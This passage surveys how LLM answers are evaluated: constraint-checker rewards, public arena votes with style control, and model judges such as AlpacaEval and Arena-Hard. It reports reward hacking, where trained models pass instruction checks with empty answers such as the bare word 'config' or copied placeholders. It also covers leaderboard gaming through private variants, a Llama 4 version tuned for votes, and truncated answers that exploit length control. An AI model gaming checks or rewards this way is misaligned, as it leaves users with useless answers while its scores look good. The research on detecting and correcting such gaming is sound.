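
Some constraints make it hard for anyone to write a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even a skilled writer would produce an awkward summary, and judges who look only at the request would mark it down. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench manually and excluded outright conflicts between request and constraint, but an answer that satisfies both may still read badly.

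Prompts that a model already passed before training help to separate avoidable losses in quality from unavoidable ones, because the original answers show a level of quality the model could reach while meeting the constraint. Among answers that still passed after training, checker-only training lowered quality by 1.26 points on average, while CALIF left it unchanged. One such prompt asked what a piece of code does, with no word used more than five times. The original model gave a short explanation that passed and scored 7. After checker-only training, the model answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1.

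On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checker reward and by 0.28 with CALIF. Part of the larger drop may be a reasonable tradeoff for satisfying harder constraints, since the two methods did not learn to pass the same prompts.

Models gave all the quality scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol was usually the only judge in the training experiments. It was instructed to consider how well an answer followed the constraints, although the score was supposed to cover only the request. Such a judge may be unreliable on small differences, but it should easily recognize that "config" explains nothing.

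The size of the models is a more serious limit. None had more than 8 billion parameters, and their answers averaged only 4.51 out of 10 before training. CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well, which is more plausible for a larger model. But a larger model may also find other ways to exploit the reward.

### Other remedies

Pyatkin and colleagues add a reward model to the checker. An answer that satisfies at least one constraint gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7, roughly the average score, and loses 0.5 otherwise. Tülu 3 then scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5. They describe the drop in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, where the model scored 86.1. On IFBench, however, it scored only 30, compared with 44.6 with the checker alone. A reward model can also add its own biases. They used Tülu 3's reward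 model, which strongly favoured Markdown in tests by Sun and colleagues.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, instead use a model judge to check whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer earns a reward only if it passes both this intent check and the tests of its constraints. To measure cheating, they wrote trap instructions, such as one that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" as an example. A model that copies the example counts as cheating. The intent check lowered the cheating rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only program-based checks as the reward, the rate reached 65.7%.

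With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average on general tests barely changed. The traps detect only four known tricks, including copied placeholders and trivial repetition, so a model with a low rate could still give other kinds of empty answer.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus from a model judge. For Tülu 3, a 30-billion-parameter judge led to higher response quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9 against 29.8). The thinking version of Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. The quality comparison is biased towards the judge because the researchers used the same scoring instructions for the bonus and the final test. CALIF's practical advantage is that it needs no second model during training.

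Another option is to change the order of training stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions with checker rewards can lower its scores on ArenaHard, a test of how well answers match human preferences. The paper therefore puts this stage first and uses later preference training to recover the lost performance, reporting a negligible effect on instruction following. After the instruction stage, the model scored 83.13% on IFBench. A recovery on ArenaHard does not show that answers to constrained prompts also recovered, because a model could answer ordinary requests well and still give five bare numbers when a constraint requires them.

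## Votes from users on public leaderboards

The experiments with checker rewards used prompts assembled by researchers and quality scores from model judges. On a public leaderboard, or arena, users supply the prompts and vote on the responses, but the votes do not include their reasons.

### From a vote to a rank

On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), users who prefer neither answer can call a tie or mark both as bad. A tie counts as half a win for each model in the Bradley–Terry regression. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. New and leading models appear in more matches, and the regression reweights the votes to correct for this.

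Arena estimates each model's strength with a confidence interval, so it publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by estimated strength, and the rank spread gives the best and worst positions consistent with the intervals. Suppose three models have intervals of 1,495 to 1,505, 1,490 to 1,500, and 1,470 to 1,480. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2, and the leader may not be stronger than the runner-up. The third model's interval lies entirely below the other two, so it is third by both kinds of rank.

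### Adding style to the regression

A model that wins because its answers are long gets the same credit as one that wins because its answers are correct. To separate the two, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The β values are the models' strengths. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, headers, bold text or lists. If f_A and f_B are the amounts of a feature in the two answers, z starts as

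(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

which makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers then rescale the values so that one unit is one standard deviation across all matches.

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients γ together. If longer answers win more often than those strengths predict, the coefficient for length is positive, and a model that always writes long answers gets less credit for its wins. The same coefficients apply to every prompt, whether the user asked for a table, forbade lists or said nothing about form.

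A coefficient γ multiplies the odds of winning by e^γ, which some studies report as a percentage change. For example, if a feature raises the odds by 11%, the odds in an even match go from 1:1 to 1.11:1. The chance of winning then rises from 50% to 1.11/2.11, or 52.6%, which is fewer than three extra wins in 100 matches. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, an 11% increase in the odds equals 18 points.

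### Length and formatting in the votes

In the first regression results from Chatbot Arena, in 2024, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even match, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and that for bold text to 0.056, because longer answers tend to contain more of both.

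With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for headers was 0.029, and the one for emoji was −0.004, practically zero. Tone also mattered far less than length, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones.

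Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer. If so, these models won by following an instruction, and correcting for tone would give them less credit for doing so.

A recent small arena shows how much the coefficients can vary. In an experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and visitors compared the results with each other and with Nvidia's own tuned version. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The agents then retrained their models using the votes, and a second round of voting followed. The table compares the style coefficients, which all four regressions define in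 nearly the same way:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes and have wide margins of error. Even so, the preference for lists was clear in both rounds and much larger than on Chatbot Arena. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

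Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collected votes from registered users of the company's chat application. While they were talking to one model, the application offered them a comparison with another. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures total less than 100%, presumably because users could also declare a tie.

Those win rates do not account for which models wrote the long answers. In a regression that accounted for this, users still tended to prefer longer answers and more Markdown, and they also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with more careful thought, although slower models may also have given better answers. With controls for length, Markdown and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from first to fourth place,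 and GPT-5 Chat took the lead.

### The French arena

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of its votes on 116 models, using only the text users could see when they voted. They standardised the raw difference between the two answers rather than the proportional difference, so their coefficients are not comparable with Arena's.

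In their results, the estimate for one feature depends heavily on what else is in the regression. When bold text was considered alone, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This figure fell to 19% when the other formatting features were included, and to 11% when the researchers also added length and several measures of language, on a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. The estimate for lists fell from 17% to 7% and then to 2%, which was not clearly different from zero.

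Bold text and varied vocabulary had the two most stable correlations with winning. The researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, which is almost unrelated to answer length. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 53.9% chance instead of 50%. Most other studies of style in arenas don't adjust for vocabulary variety, so their adjusted rankings still reflect it.

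In the full regression, bold text was also associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single user message, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Users may rely less on bold text once they know a model better. However, they choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The task may matter too. When prompts were roughly sorted by keyword, the estimate for bold text was negative for translation, but this could easily be chance.

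None of these features predicts individual votes well. Adding length and language to a regression with formatting raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Small effects can move so many models because a model that often uses bold text gains a little in nearly every match, and neighbouring models often have similar scores. On Scale AI's leaderboard, for example, five models scored within 16 points of one another.

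### Is the adjusted ranking a better measure of capability?

Style control would be easier to justify if the adjusted ranking agreed better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether it does by correlating three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
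|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The results give no support to the idea that the adjusted ranking measures capability better. They also do not establish that it is worse, because every confidence interval for a change included zero and the seven comparisons are not independent, since they use the same pool of models.

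Some individual changes look like improvements. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the order with style control more believable, but the comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven benchmarks, included neither model, so it can't confirm that this order is more accurate.

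The benchmarks are also an imperfect standard because they concentrate on science, mathematics and programming, while many users of a general arena want advice, explanations or help with writing. A ranking could become a better guide for those users without agreeing more closely with a mathematics test. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Compar:IA already lets visitors switch between the two and applies style control by default, as Arena has since May 2025.

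### Distortion or part of the answer

One interpretation of these results is that length and formatting distort the vote by making weak answers look authoritative. Surge AI makes this argument, saying that voters skim for two seconds and reward bold headers, bullets and emoji. The company sells human-labelled data and evaluation work to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. It checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

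Such examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not that formatting was the reason. The 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret. Tossing a coin between two answers would produce about the same rate, so by Surge AI's standard the votes would contain almost no information. That is hard to reconcile with the correlations of about 0.7 between the raw Compar:IA ranking and the two benchmarks that share the most models with it, unless votes on the two sites are very different. The 2025 study of Chatbot Arena also does not support the claim about emoji.

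The other interpretation is that users want the style itself, or something it signals. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings may help a reader find the relevant part. One pattern in Compar:IA's votes fits this interpretation. When the answers were short, one standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% when they were already long. This would be expected if readers mainly disliked answers that left something out.

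After the first round of the RSI Arena experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model, without commenting on any pattern in them. The agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced the lowest-rated model, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After retraining, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the model's gap to Nvidia's model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Style control is meant to remove any gain that comes only from a bias toward longer answers, so either the new answers were better, or a regression with one coefficient for length understates how much voters dislike very short answers.

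Models could also succeed with shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra's model cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with Nvidia's model under style control. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores.

### Why more votes would not settle it

A model that writes longer answers than its rivals may win more votes because the extra text is useful, such as a warning about a common mistake, or because readers vote for whatever looks more substantial, even when the extra text only repeats the question. The lengths and votes could be identical in both cases, so a regression that adjusts for length would lower the model's score by the same amount. That would penalise a better answer in the first case and remove a distortion in the second. More votes of the same kind would make the length coefficient more precise but would not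 show which case applies.

Giving each model its own strength helps a little, because it accounts for differences between models that hold across all prompts. It cannot account for a model's answer to a particular prompt being longer because it contains more useful content. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

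A randomised trial could separate the effect of formatting from the quality of the answer. In each match, the site would choose one of the two answers at random and remove its bold text without changing any words. Because the choice would not depend on the prompt, the model or the quality of the answer, the bold text would have to be the reason if the unaltered answers won more often over many matches. If they won 52.6% of the time, the site would need about 2,900 decisive votes, a small number for a large arena, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

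LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending one in September 2026. Length is harder to test this way, because doubling an answer's length means changing its content. Like the paired-answer experiments, a trial of bold text would not show whether the formatting helps readers or only pleases them. To find that out, researchers would have to test what readers learned or whether they noticed a mistake.

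### Private testing and Llama 4

Developers can also use an arena to choose which model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena leading up to Llama 4's release. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

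Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has a random error with standard deviation s, the best of N scores exceeds the true value by an average of about 1.5s for 10 variants, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50. To see how large the error is, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so s was about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would have scored about 20 points above the true value on average.

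The researchers' simulation gives a larger gain, but they describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would vary. The company puts the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap. Both sides can be right, since chance can move a model past four competitors even when the margins overlap.

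Variants usually differ in quality as well. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and new votes would not remove any real difference between them. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit of the site. But the votes measure popularity with voters, so a developer who tests many variants will tend to select longer answers or a warmer tone if those win votes.

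Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, that differed from the model it released to the public. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned this version specifically for the leaderboard. When asked "what time is it?", it produced bold text, bullets and emoji but didn't answer the question. It dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

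Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers who offer a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Developers may still test several private variants, but Arena treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

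Developers may also train on data from the arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

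### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

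Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were upsets in which the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets are influential because how much a vote affects the ratings depends on how far the result is from the prediction. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the difference is 0.95, compared with 0.05 if it wins.

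| Votes | Removals that change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Tamara Broderick, the senior author of this work, suggests in MIT's news article *Study* (2026) that some of the influential votes may have come from mis-clicks or lapses of attention. Huang and colleagues attribute the greater stability of MT-Bench to its expert judges and carefully written questions. It is probably also more stable because it compares only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them.

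These are worst cases, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and rank spreads are designed to show such ties. However, the researchers also found leaderboards where one model was the only leader even after allowing for confidence intervals, but no longer was after they removed a small share of the votes. A small difference in raw rank is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

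### One ranking for many users

Even a perfectly stable ranking is an average over users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each match. They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

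That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because each user cast so few votes. The average user entered 59 different prompts, and the data cover 20 models, so a typical model took part in about six of a user's matches. With six evenly balanced matches, a model's rating has a standard error of about 140 points. If the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 points, individual rankings would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall one, even if every user had the same taste. Gârbacea and colleagues do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from this noise.

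The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also suggests a problem with the estimates, since both figures come from the same votes. With so few matches, the Bradley–Terry model can assign an extremely high strength to a model that won its only two matches. Elo ratings are less extreme because, with the researchers' settings, they move by at most 32 points per match.

Better evidence that users' tastes differ comes from a test of whether a user's topics and writing style predict that user's ratings. These features reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with assuming that everyone shares the average ratings. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, so the improvement is probably smaller for new users.

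## Win rates computed by a model judge

Collecting votes takes too long for a developer who wants to compare every new version of a model during training. In 2023, researchers began using language models to choose the better of two answers and reporting how often each model's answers won. A model judge can compare answers to hundreds of prompts for about $20.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

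*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, mathematics and coding. For example, a model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and must then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The judge, GPT-4, either compares two models' answers or scores each answer separately. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

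The same study found serious faults in the judges. To test for order effects, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude v1 did so in only 24%, and usually chose whichever answer came first. The researchers also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 for 9%. The usual remedy for order effects is to judge every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time.

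AlpacaEval has 805 simple instructions and compares every model with one fixed baseline model. This saves money, because ranking 22 models takes 21 sets of comparisons instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair. In the second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

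Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and drew 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. The judge first writes its own answer, then gives one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It sees each pair of answers in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into a win rate against the baseline, originally a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The models' confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard, compared with 23% on MT-Bench.

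Tests of this kind are still common. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses the current version of Arena-Hard, which has 750 prompts, 250 of them for creative writing. Developers also use newer judges, including open models such as DeepSeek-V3.

### Removing length from AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's judge strongly favoured long answers, and developers could exploit this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

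P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of ΔL, and φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length adds less. In the instruction term, γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

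The researchers estimated γ_x from all the models together, then kept it fixed and fitted the other terms for each model separately. A new entry therefore does not change the scores of earlier ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the prompts:

controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the instruction term is zero, and φ is 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is then σ(0.2 + 0.61), or 69%. Removing the length term gives the corrected chance, σ(0.2), or 55%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would rise only to 73%, and the corrected chance would still be 55%.

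Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Default: raw | Default: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
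| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, a range of 41 points. With length control, the win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%, a range of 10 points. The correction worked less well for some other models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, although length control also raised all its scores, so the range shrank more in relative terms. Some of the remaining difference may be justified, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

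Correcting for length gives developers a new way to cheat. They could cut most answers to a few characters and leave only the best ones whole. The model would then lose nearly every time its answer was short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

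The main evidence for length control is that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But Chatbot Arena also measures preference, and its voters tend to choose longer answers too. The improvement suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did. It cannot show that the corrected ranking measures response quality better, because the judge and the voters could both favour the same superficial features.

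Arena-Hard can apply Chatbot Arena's style control, which adjusts for length and Markdown. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its raw score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the default's 41.7. Telling the model to use more Markdown hardly changed its raw score (44.9) but lowered its style-controlled score to 34.9, because the regression subtracted the usual benefit of Markdown even though this model had gained almost nothing from it.

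### How judges weigh style and correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argued in *Style Outweighs Substance* that style largely determines these verdicts. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

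The correlation for style is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The instructions defined good style as varied vocabulary and sentence structure without unnecessary lists, so a high mark for style was not supposed to reward bullet points. Scores for style, completeness and correctness also rose and fell together. In a factor analysis by Feuer and colleagues, which looks for shared causes behind several scores, all three depended about equally on one common factor. The judge may have formed a general impression of each answer and marked all three criteria accordingly, which would make the correlation nearly perfect even if style had no special influence.

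A second experiment gives better evidence, because it changed the answers. The researchers took the responses of one eight-billion-parameter model and altered them in four ways, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Made sarcastic and rude | 96% |

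A judge that gives weight to truth should penalise a false statement more than brevity. However, the changes differed greatly in size. In the paper's example, the factual error reverses one line of advice in a long answer about building a chatbot. The sarcastic version, which follows instructions to annoy the reader, changes nearly every sentence. Most people would probably reject it too. The results show that the judge penalises one serious error in a long answer only lightly, but not how it would choose between a fully correct answer in a poor style and a mostly wrong one in a good style.

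Superficial additions did not always raise a model's score. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look authoritative, the model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often described the references as unnecessary.

The rankings also agreed only weakly with tests that have known answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.9.

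Comparisons of the same model before and after preference training are more informative. Feuer and colleagues took three models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on different data and compared each with a version that had also gone through DPO. They used 19 existing benchmarks to measure knowledge, instruction following and safety. Instruction following came from IFEval and the corresponding part of LiveBench. The changes, in points, were:

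| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

DPO raised win rates and lowered knowledge scores every time. None of the changes in instruction following was clear, since each score had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model's win rate rose from 18.0% to 40.8% without a measurable improvement in adherence. A point means something different on each test, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. But reporting only the Arena-Hard score would hide the decline in knowledge.

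### Choosing between answers of similar quality

A pairwise judge usually has to pick a winner, even when the answers are almost equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined how stable these choices are. Two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. They also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict. The average difference between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that judges often choose a winner with little evidence of a real difference in quality.

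The instability varied greatly between pairs. For half of them, at most about 5% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict, but for one pair 56% did, which is possible because ties were a third outcome. Yagubyan chose competitive pairs, so the average instability is probably higher than in ordinary use. The order of the answers also varied at random between repetitions, which may explain some of the changes.

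Two answers with similar marks may still differ in quality. Both answers averaged over 9 out of 10, which left the judges little room to express a preference through marks. If a judge gives two answers nearly the same mark but chooses the same one in 48 of 50 comparisons, the choices may reflect a difference that the marks are too coarse to show.

Landesberg (2026) found evidence for this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, once by marking each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing them directly. Although it had 101 possible marks, it used only about 20, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. In direct comparisons, only 3.9% tied. Landesberg measured the benefit as

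recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of perfect choices − quality of random choices).

Recovery was 21.1% with marks and 61.2% with direct comparison. In the 3,662 pairs where the marks tied but a reference score favoured one answer, direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

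Landesberg used the reference scores that came with the dataset without checking them against votes, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another score. The pairs also included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the overall recovery look better. Neither problem explains why direct comparison did so much better than marks on the same pairs.

The two studies are compatible. A judge that is right about 66% of the time on close pairs is detecting something, but its verdict on any one of them is weak evidence. Averaging over many prompts helps if the errors are random. If a judge makes random errors on 14% of prompts, a true win rate of 60% will appear as

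0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57%.

Random errors by the judge pull win rates towards 50% without reversing the order of the models, but a consistent preference for length or formatting does not average out.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge's overall consistency is a poor guide to how well it ranks. They had six small and medium-sized judges compare school texts and student essays that humans had rated. Most of the inconsistency came from pairs with similar ratings, where a wrong verdict does little harm to the ranking. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders of a pair only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Consistency on pairs with very different ratings predicted ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency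 did.

This is reassuring for a leaderboard whose models differ widely in quality, but less helpful to a developer comparing two versions of one model, because the paired answers will mostly be similar in quality.

### What a win rate leaves out

Even a judge that made no mistakes would leave several problems, because they come from the way a win rate combines verdicts. A win counts the same whether the answer is slightly better or far better. Suppose a perfect judge scores two models on 100 prompts. Model A wins 60 of them by one point each and loses 40 by five points each. Its win rate is 60%, but its average difference from model B is

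(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4 points.

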